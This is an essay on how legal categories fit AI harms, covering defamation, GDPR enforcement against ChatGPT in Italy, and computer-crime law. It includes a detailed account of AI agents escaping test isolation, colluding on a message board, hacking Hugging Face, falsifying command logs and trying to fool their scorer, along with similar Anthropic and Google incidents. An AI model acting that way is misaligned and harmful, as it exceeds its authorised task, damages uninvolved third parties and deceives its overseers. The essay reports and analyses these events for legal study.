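# Which Law AI Risk Falls Under, and What Each Legal Category Leaves Out

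## What a legal category decides

Most of the law that courts and regulators apply to artificial intelligence is older than the technology. Legislatures wrote it for personal data, consumer goods, advertising, banks or weapons exports, and officials now have to decide which of these an AI system most resembles. Each of these bodies of law is a legal category, which protects a particular interest, applies after a particular event, and gives a particular authority a limited set of remedies. The category therefore affects which harms count, who may act on them, and how early they may act.

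US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a guide for policymakers from the Institute for Law & AI. The press calls all of these bills "AI legislation", though they cover matters as different as faked videos, biased decision software and AI systems that go rogue. Rogue systems are the hardest of these to fit into a legal category, because much existing law assumes that a person or a company did something wrong with a tool, and a rogue system does something nobody asked it to do.

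### One false sentence, four kinds of law

False claims about real people are an easier case, and they show how much depends on the choice of legal category. In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, began a legal complaint because OpenAI's ChatGPT had produced the false claim that he went to prison for bribery. In 2025 the American activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta, whose Llama model had falsely placed him at the January 6, 2021 riot in Washington. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) treats both as ordinary defamation.

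Other lawyers could classify the same sentence differently. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), it is inaccurate personal data. It might also be the output of a badly designed product. If the company advertised its chatbot as reliable, a consumer agency could call the whole arrangement a deceptive practice, meaning business conduct that misleads consumers. These classifications differ in six ways: whose interest the law protects, what event triggers it, who bears the duty, whether it applies before or after harm, what someone must prove, and what the authority can order.

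| | Data protection (EU) | Product liability (US) | Consumer protection (US) | Defamation (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | The person the data describe | People a product injures | Consumers who rely on a company's claims | The person's reputation |
| Triggering event | Processing of personal data | Injury from a defective product | Misleading or unfair business conduct | Publication of a false, damaging statement |
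| Who bears the duty | The organisation that decides why and how to process the data | Manufacturer and sellers | The business | The publisher |
| Before or after harm | Both | After | Both: conduct likely to mislead is enough | After |
| What someone must prove | That the data are inaccurate | A defect, and that it caused the injury | That the conduct would mislead, on a point that matters to buyers | Falsity, publication and at least negligence |
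| Authority and orders | Data protection authority: correction, erasure, a halt to processing, fines | Court: damages | Federal Trade Commission or state attorney general: an end to the practice, and in many states penalties | Court: damages, sometimes an injunction |

A data protection authority could order the correction Hood presumably wants most, without proof that OpenAI was careless. Product liability law mainly compensates bodily injury and property damage, so a plaintiff harmed only in his reputation may get nothing even after showing a defect. An agency brings a deceptive-practice case on behalf of the chatbot's users, who may not include Hood, so the case could force the company to change its advertising and still leave the false claim in place. Defamation law does protect him, but only if the company was at fault. According to Dickinson, a plaintiff can show fault by proving either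 that a defective design led to the statement or that the company learned of the statement and kept publishing it when it could have corrected the error. A plaintiff cannot show fault the second way if the company fixes errors promptly on notice.

Remedies can also reach much further than the original complaint. Curl and Rozenshtein note that the Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies to delete entire models in egregious cases of data misuse. Several of these laws can apply at once, but each authority has its own budget and expertise, and a complaint that fails under one law does not automatically proceed under another.

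### Framing contests

A framing contest is a dispute over what kind of problem something is, and so over which law and which authority should deal with it. In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider called the definition of the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power". He reasoned that a society cannot fight over everything at once, so whoever defines the conflict also decides who is on each side and how many bystanders join in. The losing side has a reason to widen the fight. For example, a dispute over whether a chatbot libelled one mayor has two parties, but it would involve millions of people if it became a dispute over whether chatbots are safe for the public.

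Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), added an account of how such a shift happens. They paired the policy image, how people understand an issue, with the policy venue, the institution with authority to decide it. Civilian nuclear power was one of their main cases. In the 1950s its public image was cheap energy and scientific progress, and the Atomic Energy Commission, one joint committee of Congress and the industry made most of the decisions among themselves. Opponents could not win there, so they recast nuclear power as dangerous and took the issue to licensing hearings, courts, state regulators and other congressional committees. Each new venue gave the new image more publicity, which brought in further venues.

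Framing also affects what officials write down. In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star studied working classifications such as the international list of diseases and causes of death. People who use a scheme every day stop noticing that somebody chose its headings, and whatever fits no heading ends up under "other", where it is hard to study. A regulator whose complaint form has boxes for inaccurate data and unwanted marketing will collect a great deal of evidence about both but very little about an AI agent that ignored an instruction to stop.

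### How old law takes in new technology

Lawyers argue these contests largely by analogy. *Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard, 2021) divides the resulting doubts into three kinds: whether and how an existing rule applies, whether applying it still serves the rule's purpose, and which institution should decide. Its example is a self-driving car and a speed limit that legislators wrote for human drivers. The limit may no longer serve its purpose if it exists because people react slowly, but it still does if it exists to save fuel. The choice of institution is also difficult, because a court can extend the rule to the new car but cannot rewrite it, and a road safety agency may know little about robots.

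When it is unclear whether a rule applies, the same facts can often be described as either a gap in the law or an overlap between laws. Crootof and Ard borrow a classroom example from the law professor Kiel Brennan-Marquez, who asks students to imagine one set of laws for houses, another for boats, and then the invention of the houseboat. Someone who sees an overlap will ask which set should prevail, while someone who sees a gap will ask for a houseboat statute. The description can affect the outcome, so interested parties choose one that helps them. Crootof and Ard mention a ride-sharing platform whose lawyer insists that it is just a "data company". Sometimes no single description prevails, as with cryptocurrency, which different American regulators have classed as a currency, a security and a commodity, with different obligations each time.

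The outcome of *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo*, a 2014 US Supreme Court case, depended almost entirely on the choice of comparison. Aereo rented small antennas to subscribers, who used them to watch broadcast television over the internet. The company compared its service to a home antenna with a recorder, which earlier cases had allowed. The majority compared it to cable transmission and found infringement. The dissenting justices compared it to a copy shop that gives its patrons a library card, which would make the users responsible for any infringement. Each comparison captures something true about the service. Crootof and Ard advise asking which features matter for the rule's purpose. A car's four wheels, for example, matter for an axle standard but not for a speed limit. Ryan Calo's book *Law and Technology* goes further. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal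 of legal scholarship, Calo argues that intuition and analogy are no longer enough and proposes a four-step method to replace them.

A careful reading of an old rule can still produce a strange result. Crootof and Ard describe a group of experts who had to decide whether a military operation against civilian data counts as an attack on a civilian "object". The experts answered no, because data are neither visible nor tangible. On that reading, the law of war lets an army erase a bank's accounts even though it forbids destroying a branch.

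### What risk regulation brings with it

Lawmakers have often approached AI through risk regulation, which is also used in environmental, health and safety law. Kaminski's *Regulating the Risks of AI*, a 2023 study of American and European laws and draft laws, found them converging on one pattern, in which a system's dangers are assessed and reduced before it is used. This pattern has what she calls "policy baggage". It assumes that the technology will be used, so whether to use it at all is seldom considered. It also focuses on populations more than on individuals and usually provides no compensation to those it fails to protect.

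Risk regulation also favours harms that people can measure, because formal risk analysis multiplies the probability of an event by the size of the loss. Kaminski cites an observation that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to consider terrorist attacks on the ground that nobody could quantify the chance of one. Even when there are numbers, they can rest on policy choices that look scientific. For example, regulators who had to translate animal studies of carcinogens into safe levels for people settled on a factor of one hundred.

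Kaminski was writing mainly about software for hiring, health care and driving. Her argument gives reasons both for and against using risk regulation on systems that escape human direction. Risk regulation acts before the harm, and she grants that it is arguably well suited to precautions against wide-scale catastrophe. But nobody has a credible frequency for a catastrophe that has never happened, which the formula requires. She also found that the AI laws and drafts made little use of mandatory kill switches, emergency protocols and thresholds for shutting a system down, the tools most relevant to a machine people may be unable to stop. Much also depends on which regulator is in charge, and she points out that one used to overseeing data processing probably has more relevant expertise than one used to approving elevators.

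Some of the borrowed tools were also designed for an older kind of AI. In *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue that policymakers designed audits and impact assessments around predictive AI, software with one defined task such as scoring loan applicants. An auditor can test such a system on past cases whose outcomes are known. A general model has no single task to test it on, and its behaviour changes with each prompt and each round of further training. Rules aimed at the model as a whole then rely on size or computing power, which are easy to measure but indicate little about harm in any one application. Wang and colleagues would regulate uses and impacts instead. That is sensible for loan scoring or legal drafting, but it helps less when a model acts outside every use its developer had in mind, because a rule about permitted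 uses cannot be applied until the damage appears.

### Misalignment, loss of control and internal deployment

Misalignment means an AI system pursues something other than what its developer or user intended. For example, a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a program that fails its tests, and the agent rewrites the tests so that the broken program passes.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Suppose an agent uses stolen passwords to copy itself to outside servers. Its operators switch off the original, but the copies keep running.

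Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own unreleased model inside the company. For example, a developer might have a model write and test code for its successor months before any customer can use either.

Misalignment, loss of control and internal deployment can occur separately. The coding agent is misaligned but still under control, because the programmer can read the change and undo it. A well-behaved model can be in internal deployment for a year without incident. The legal difficulty is greatest when all three coincide, as they can when a company tests a powerful agent on its own machines. Nobody has bought anything, no consumer has read an advertisement, and there may be no injured person until very late. All three coincided in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

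American gun law has a comparable gap, which Crootof and Ard use as an example. Federal rules apply to the sale and transfer of firearms but barely address making them at home for personal use. That was reasonable before 3D printers, when making a gun at home took rare skill and expensive tools. AI laws that apply at release or sale, as much of the EU AI Act does, rest on a similar assumption, that the danger begins at that point.

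### Looking for loss of control in a list of harms

Curl and Rozenshtein's guide is a fair test of whether this matters in practice because it is recent, it is written for people who draft and debate laws, and its main advice is to name the harm before choosing the remedy. It sorts AI harms into six groups: misinformation and disinformation, bias in automated decisions, privacy and surveillance, economic harm and inequality from automation, security threats, and psychological harm. Curl and Rozenshtein describe the list as illustrative, not comprehensive.

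Loss of control has no group of its own. The closest group is security threats, where the examples are mass-produced phishing emails, hidden instructions that let an attacker take over someone's chatbot session, autonomous weapons, and help with biological or chemical weapons. In every example, a person or a state uses AI as a weapon or attacks it. But the group also includes the two statutes with the best claim to cover loss of control, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both 2025 statutes require large developers of frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. Curl and Rozenshtein call them a de facto national standard for catastrophic AI risks.

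The idea also appears elsewhere in the guide. The abstract mentions rogue AI systems. A passage on enforcement lists autonomous AI systems, foreign adversaries and anonymous wrongdoers among the actors that ordinary legal process struggles to reach. The guide also includes kill switches among the design features a law might require. The phrase "loss of control" occurs once, in the title of a RAND report in a footnote. Another footnote cites a piece by the evaluation group METR whose title warns that models can be dangerous before public deployment.

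Although the guide's list of harms is only illustrative, a missing heading matters because the guide uses the harm as the first step toward choosing a remedy. For intentional misuse, Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that responsibility may belong with the end user. For unpredictable system failures, they look to developers and deployers, though their example is a chatbot that makes things up. A legislator who files a runaway agent under security threats could easily arrive at identity checks on cloud computing customers, which would do nothing about a model that its own developer is running. The guide also covers only harms from using AI, not harms from creating it. Curl and Rozenshtein draw that line to set aside energy use and copyright, but a model that breaks out during testing doesn't fit clearly on either side.

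### The case for general law

Many lawyers would say that this overstates the importance of categories. Even Crootof and Ard hold that most existing law can govern most new technology most of the time. Someone who invents a new device must still obey commercial law when selling it and pay damages after hitting someone with it. Dickinson builds a full position on this observation. He argues that defamation law already covers chatbots because it never required a human author, only a false statement that someone published with fault, and that negligence and product liability already cover self-driving cars. He accepts that new technology often calls for some legal innovation, but he thinks courts usually need only clarify how the old rule applies, and that new statutes should be rare, modest and general.

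History supports Dickinson in at least some cases. When elevators alarmed the public around 1900, courts applied the familiar duty of reasonable care. Legislatures added rules on rope strength and operators' ages, and Minnesota required licensed attendants, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. Dickinson expects AI statutes to age as badly as those rules did, because lawmakers cannot know enough about a fast-moving field and the largest companies will help write the rules. A category that legislators create for today's models could be obsolete in a few years and still bind everyone.

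California has taken a middle position on one point. According to Curl and Rozenshtein, its AB 316 prevents a defendant from escaping responsibility by arguing that an AI agent acted autonomously. This keeps the existing legal category from failing on a technicality without creating a new one.

Dickinson acknowledges that general law comes under strain in some cases, such as when a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that was never there. The cause might be a coding choice, poor training data or an unforeseen interaction between subsystems, and even a detailed investigation may not establish which. One option he offers is to leave the law unchanged, since not every accident victim is entitled to compensation. That is defensible for car accidents, which are frequent and limited in size, so courts and insurers can learn from many of them. It is much weaker for loss of control over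 AI, where the first serious case could be very large and irreversible. Curl and Rozenshtein regard irreversible harm as the strongest ground for acting in advance, but they add that prevention requires someone to predict the harm correctly, and Dickinson's doubts about legislators still apply to such predictions.

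## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

The Hugging Face break-in did limited, repairable damage, so it is not an example of the irreversible harm that makes acting after the fact look inadequate. But it was a real loss of control that reached the computers of a company with no part in the test, and investigators have described it in unusual detail.

### What happened

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards switched off to see what the models could do without them. It intended each agent to work alone, without open access to the internet.

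OpenAI's August technical report identifies two models behind the agents. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use in a more restricted form. The other, which carried out most of the attack, was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release.

The behaviour began before the test, in May, when agents in training runs started leaving notes for one another. An internal team noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that the run did not have to stop. After an outage on July 4, security staff found that agents had taken over an internal service. The staff took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew of and let cyber evaluations resume on July 7. Agents got around the isolation again the next day.

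On July 10, an agent found exposed login credentials for Hugging Face accounts online and shared them with other agents. Between July 11 and July 13, agents ran their own commands on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and read some private data. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one worker to having administrative access across several groups of machines.

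Hugging Face first made the attack public on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system but could not tell whose it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. By its own account, OpenAI did not know that its agents had carried out the attack until July 20, a week after it ended. Its staff found the evidence that day, after an alert about agents attacking the company's own research computers. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on July 21.

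### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI published its technical report on August 26. On the same day, the evaluation group METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which it had prepared with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. According to that report, about 1,200 agents found one another on an improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

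Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as written. They soon worked out how to produce the correct flags without breaking into anything, but after reading a paper about ExploitGym, they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained each flag. They looked for ways to fool the scorer, and hoped Hugging Face held records of other test runs that would show how the scorer worked. METR concluded that this was the main motive, more than stealing answers. OpenAI said in July that the models were after test solutions, but its August account is much closer to METR's. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how flags were obtained, and would have accepted the ones the agents already had.

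No person told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and many of them recognised that it was outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning, "This is arguably unauthorized." More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents also falsified part of the record of their own commands. The falsifications METR found were small trials, and the agents said they were trying to deceive the automated scorer, not people.

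METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, took no fee and had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. The team relied heavily on AI models to search the transcripts, and it warns that those models were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. The agreed scope left out whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, so the report is good evidence about why the agents acted as they did, but a court deciding whether OpenAI was careless would need other evidence.

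Several of these facts make existing law hard to apply. The main model was unreleased and nobody was physically hurt, so laws that depend on a release or an injury may not apply. No employee ordered the attack, which makes it hard to identify a wrongdoer. Hugging Face was not harmed as a customer of OpenAI, and in the only customer relationship OpenAI describes, OpenAI was the customer. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, by Arnold and Llerena (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI, calls Hugging Face an "uninvolved third party".

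### Similar incidents at Anthropic and Google

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations, in incidents going back to April. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left a connection open. In one incident, Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models mostly believed everything they met was part of the exercise. This reading is convenient for Anthropic, and its own evidence complicates it. In all four runs of another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised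 that its target was real and continued, whereas a newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion.

Google confirmed on September 18 that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, also during a test run by Irregular. Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that the exercise involved a fictional company with the same name as a real one, and that internet access was available by mistake. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. It stopped once it identified the companies as real. Google said it had contacted those affected and worked with its partner on changes to the testing process.

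### Computer crime without a criminal

Hugging Face first described the July event as a security incident, and OpenAI first called it "an unprecedented cyber incident". American lawyers would treat such an incident under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, which protects nearly every computer connected to the internet. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) noted that a person who knowingly broke into another organisation's systems this way would be committing a crime.

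The difficulty is the state of mind the Act requires. Another law firm, Ballard Spahr, reviewed the Act's main offences in *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026). The table lists those offences and adds one more, which covers causing damage and loss even without recklessness.

| Offence | What the person must do | State of mind about the result |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation | None beyond the intentional access |
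| Computer fraud | Knowingly access a computer without authorisation | Intent to defraud |
| Damage by harmful code | Knowingly transmit the code | Intent to cause damage |
| Reckless damage | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation | Recklessness about the damage |
| Damage and loss | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation | None beyond the intentional access |

OpenAI's staff meant the agents to attack practice targets, not Hugging Face. The agents did aim at Hugging Face, but they probably cannot commit the offence themselves. On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to address AI agents under the Act, in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). Perplexity makes a web browser with an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant gets instructions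 from Perplexity's servers, but only the user's own browser communicates with Amazon. The Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the court read "whoever" to mean a person. It classed the assistant as a tool and held that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon.

This reasoning does not clear OpenAI, because the facts that protected Perplexity are missing. No customer directed the agents, and they ran on OpenAI's computers. If an agent is a tool, these agents were presumably OpenAI's tools. A prosecutor would still have to show that someone at OpenAI intended them to enter a computer without authorisation. The judges also limited their ruling to the design of Perplexity's product and, according to the law firm ZwillGen, noted that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on who is responsible for AI agents.

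Cohen and colleagues suggest that recklessness could support a case, because a company that runs a capable hacking model with its safeguards off, and with even a restricted link to the outside world, may be disregarding a known risk. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) later strengthened their argument by reporting that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI could answer that it had fixed the weaknesses it knew of before restarting the tests, and that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the message board was.

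Even strong proof of recklessness would not be enough for the reckless-damage offence, because the recklessness concerns only the damage and the access must still be intentional. Two cases that Cohen and colleagues cite involved intended access. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him, but he had meant it to enter other people's computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a court allowed a claim over a remote software update that caused unintended damage to a car's system, but Porsche had meant the update to reach the cars. OpenAI did not mean its agents to reach Hugging Face. A jury might infer intent if staff had been practically certain that the agents would break into an outside company, but neither August report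 contains evidence of that.

Corporate criminal liability does not easily solve the problem either. Under US federal law, a company is responsible for crimes that its employees and other representatives commit within the scope of their work and at least partly for its benefit. The rule transfers a person's guilt to the company, so someone must first be guilty. Some courts have let prosecutors combine what several employees knew, which could help here because one team at OpenAI saw the message board in May and another handled the outage in July. This would make the company look more reckless, but it would not create an intention that none of the employees had.

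Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing the CFAA against anyone who "utilizes AI" to break into or damage a computer. The order cannot change what a prosecutor must prove, and its wording fits a person who deliberately uses AI to attack a computer better than a company whose AI acted on its own. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their reasons before they reduce any safeguard, because a documented risk assessment can be a defence against a charge of recklessness.

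Hugging Face could also sue for its losses under the Act, but it would have to prove a violation, which raises the same problem of intent. A negligence claim is more promising. Legal experts in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* said that a plaintiff would have to show that the developer failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm, and that each incident makes the next one easier to call foreseeable. But American courts often refuse negligence damages for purely financial loss, and a private claim depends on a victim who wants to sue. In OpenAI's own announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. California has since sued OpenAI over the break-in.

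A legislature could fill the gap with a new offence. In *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya discusses the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 and asks whether it should be a crime to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real cyber harm. Fault would then depend on the developer's precautions instead of on an intention to hack. The law would need to define "release" carefully, because OpenAI never released the model that did most of the damage.

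### Who has to report a breach

Breach-reporting laws place most of their duties on the organisation that held the data. Under the EU's GDPR, the organisation responsible for personal data must notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must also tell the people affected when the risk to them is high. Every US state has a notification law, usually limited to listed kinds of personal information such as Social Security or bank account numbers. Under the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive, companies in certain sectors must give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, even when no personal data is involved.

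Hugging Face found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It reported the attack to law enforcement. It was still checking whether customer or partner data was involved, and promised to contact affected parties "as required". If the attackers obtained no personal information, the GDPR and most state notification laws would not have required it to notify anyone, however deep the intrusion went.

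These laws generally do not require the source of an intrusion to report it. Legislators had little reason to require this when the source was usually a criminal, who would not file a report. OpenAI was also partly a victim, because agents had taken over some of its research systems, but it says the attack did not affect customer data. Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI may have had no legal duty to disclose the incident, even under the new state laws on frontier AI. The EU's AI Act has its own reporting duty. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the European Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a required report on an incident in May.

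The Anthropic incidents are a stronger argument for a duty on the source. Anthropic identified all three on July 24 and notified the organisations on July 27. The two it reached had noticed nothing, although the earliest incident dated from April. A victim that is unaware of an intrusion cannot report it, and here the evidence was in the developer's own records. Hugging Face was much better placed because it had its own detection system and the staff to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events.

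### Was it a security incident?

The label fits what happened to Hugging Face. The company suffered an intrusion and could stop it without knowing who had built the agents or what the agents were trying to do. It fixed the flaws they had used, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. Much of OpenAI's response was also ordinary security work, such as tighter network access, stronger isolation and better monitoring. Security specialists also have established ways of sharing what they learn. OpenAI's agents had found flaws in another company's software, and OpenAI reported them to that company so it could fix them for other users.

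Some experts would keep the label for a different reason. Cohen and colleagues quote the view that the event was "a case of human hubris, not rogue AI", because people decided to disable the safeguards. That is a fair criticism of OpenAI, and it focuses on decisions that a court or regulator can judge, but it does not explain why hundreds of agents attacked a company nobody had asked them to attack.

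OpenAI's response in early July is the best evidence that security repairs alone were not enough. The company's staff treated the takeover of the internal service as a security problem, closed the known weaknesses and resumed testing, and agents were back on the internet a day later. The repairs had not changed how the models behaved when they faced an impossible task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the alignment implications "were not yet understood" at the time.

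OpenAI now attributes the behaviour partly to training. It identifies four patterns: cheating to get a higher score, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without permission and adopting other agents' goals. During the incident, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. In one training run that contributed to the research model, attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common, and training reinforced them. A stronger barrier could contain a model with these habits but would not remove the habits. OpenAI stopped training and running the research model and restricted access to its weights, the numerical values that determine a model's behaviour. It plans to change how it trains later models.

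Classifying every case as unauthorised access also obscures a difference between the incidents. Most of the Claude models' actions came from a false belief that Anthropic's instructions had encouraged. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had broken out of their isolation themselves and recognised that they were outside their task. For human defendants, this could be the difference between an honest mistake and a knowing crime. The distinction is irrelevant under the CFAA when the only intruder is software, but an authority needs it to decide what a developer must fix. Accurate instructions and a properly closed network might have prevented most of what happened at Anthropic. OpenAI had already tried to keep its agents off the internet, so an authority would also need to examine how it trained them.

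## Data protection: Italy and ChatGPT

In March 2023, three years before the Hugging Face break-in, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. The order came ten days after the incident that prompted it. The Garante examined how OpenAI trains its models, but its concern was personal data rather than how the models behave. It announced a €15 million fine in December 2024, but a court annulled the fine in March 2026 without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law.

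### The emergency order

On March 20, 2023, a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that strangers might also have seen subscribers' names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their payment cards. The Garante learned of the leak from press reports, opened an investigation, and issued its emergency order on March 30.

The order went far beyond the leak. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists four grounds for it. OpenAI had not told people that it was collecting their data, and it had no proper legal basis for training models on the data. ChatGPT's statements about people did not always match the facts, so the data were inaccurate. OpenAI also did not check users' ages, although its own terms set a minimum of 13, so children could receive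 unsuitable answers. This last ground is more about what a chatbot tells children than about personal data, and another authority might have treated it as a matter of child safety.

The Garante set its conditions for suspending the ban in *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), its decision of April 11. The decision contains nine measures, seven of which OpenAI had to complete by April 30. OpenAI had to publish a notice about its use of personal data for training, and let people object to that use even if they had never opened ChatGPT. It had to rely on consent or its own legitimate interest, rather than its contract with users, as the legal basis for training on their data. It also had to ask users their age. The other two measures, which had different deadlines, were a plan for verifying users' ages and an information campaign in the Italian media.

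The hardest measure required OpenAI to let people correct inaccurate data about themselves or, where this was technically impossible, have the data erased. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), which later imposed the fine, records OpenAI's reply of April 28, the day ChatGPT returned to Italy. OpenAI said it was still researching correction and that people could meanwhile send requests by email or through a form. Someone in Brian Hood's position had gained a right to ask for a correction, but no order could give OpenAI a reliable way to make the model produce one.

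The ban still achieved a good deal. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), a commentary otherwise critical of European regulators, credits the ban with bringing a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and an age check within weeks to ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used.

### The fine and the Rome judgment

The Garante adopted its final decision on November 2, 2024, and announced it on December 20. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) described the €15 million penalty as the first under the GDPR for generative AI. The Garante found that OpenAI had failed to notify it of the March 2023 leak, had not identified a legal basis before it began training, had told people too little about its use of their data and had no system for checking ages. It also penalised OpenAI over the 2023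 media campaign, because the company had arranged a newspaper interview with its technology chief and some advertisements without first agreeing the content with the Garante. It ordered OpenAI to run a new six-month campaign on radio, on television, in newspapers and online. The Garante did not penalise OpenAI for inaccuracy, one of the four original grounds.

The Tribunale di Roma (2026) accepted the first of OpenAI's ten objections, that the Garante no longer had authority over the case, and did not need the other nine. Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" rule, a company that processes data across several EU countries deals mainly with one lead authority, in the country where it has its main or only EU establishment. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so every national authority could act. On February 15, 2024, less than three weeks after the Garante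 began formal proceedings, Ireland's authority formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU establishment.

The GDPR does not specify what happens when a company acquires an establishment during a case. The judge relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already made a final decision. The opinion is not binding law, but the judge treated it as authoritative guidance. The Garante's final decision came nearly nine months after Ireland took over, so it was invalid.

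The Garante had tried to avoid this result by sending Ireland the violations it considered still in progress and keeping those that had ended before February 2024. The judge rejected this division because it would force a court to study the merits of a violation just to find out who may investigate it, and because different authorities could end up with parts of the same case. She added that other national authorities had sent their OpenAI files to Ireland.

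*Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique of the judgment, argues that the result may leave no authority in charge. Ireland's authority over OpenAI comes from the company's Irish establishment, which did not exist when ChatGPT launched, so Ireland may be unable to punish what OpenAI did then. The critique applies the same reasoning to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which about a dozen European authorities are investigating. If DeepSeek opened an EU office a month before one of them issued a fine, that fine and every other pending one would fail. The Board adopted its rule partly to prevent cases where no authority considers itself responsible, and the judge expected the Italian file to move to Dublin. But she did not explain how Ireland could punish conduct that had already ended, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle that point EU-wide.

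The judgment matters less for emergencies because, as the judge noted, the GDPR lets a national authority take urgent provisional measures even when another authority leads. She found that this exception did not apply to the fine. The Garante could still order a temporary halt quickly, but it could not count on finishing the case. By March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum, no other European authority had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period. The Garante had not yet said whether it would appeal.

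### Why this law came first

The EU's AI Act was still a draft in March 2023, but the GDPR had applied since 2018. It covers almost any handling of personal data by computer, including by companies outside the EU that offer services to people inside it. Every member state already had an authority with investigators, a complaints procedure and the power to demand documents. Under Article 58, these authorities can order a company to stop processing data, temporarily or permanently, without having to prove that anyone suffered harm.

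Other authorities have since used these powers on AI. In June 2024, Meta paused its plan to train models on Europeans' public posts after pressure from the Irish authority. It resumed almost a year later with better notices and more ways to object. In August 2024, the Irish authority went to court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train the Grok chatbot, and X gave up the practice. Italy has also banned DeepSeek's service.

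The GDPR's breadth makes it useful but may also be a weakness. Nadezhda Purtova, a legal scholar, argued in *The Law of Everything* (2018) that data protection law was on its way to covering all information. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Information can relate to people through its content, the purpose it is used for, or its effect on them, and better analysis makes more people identifiable. One of her examples is a nightlife street in Eindhoven where sensors gathered data to predict and prevent disorder. Even a record of rainfall there could count as personal data, because the people running the project used it to assess and influence visitors.

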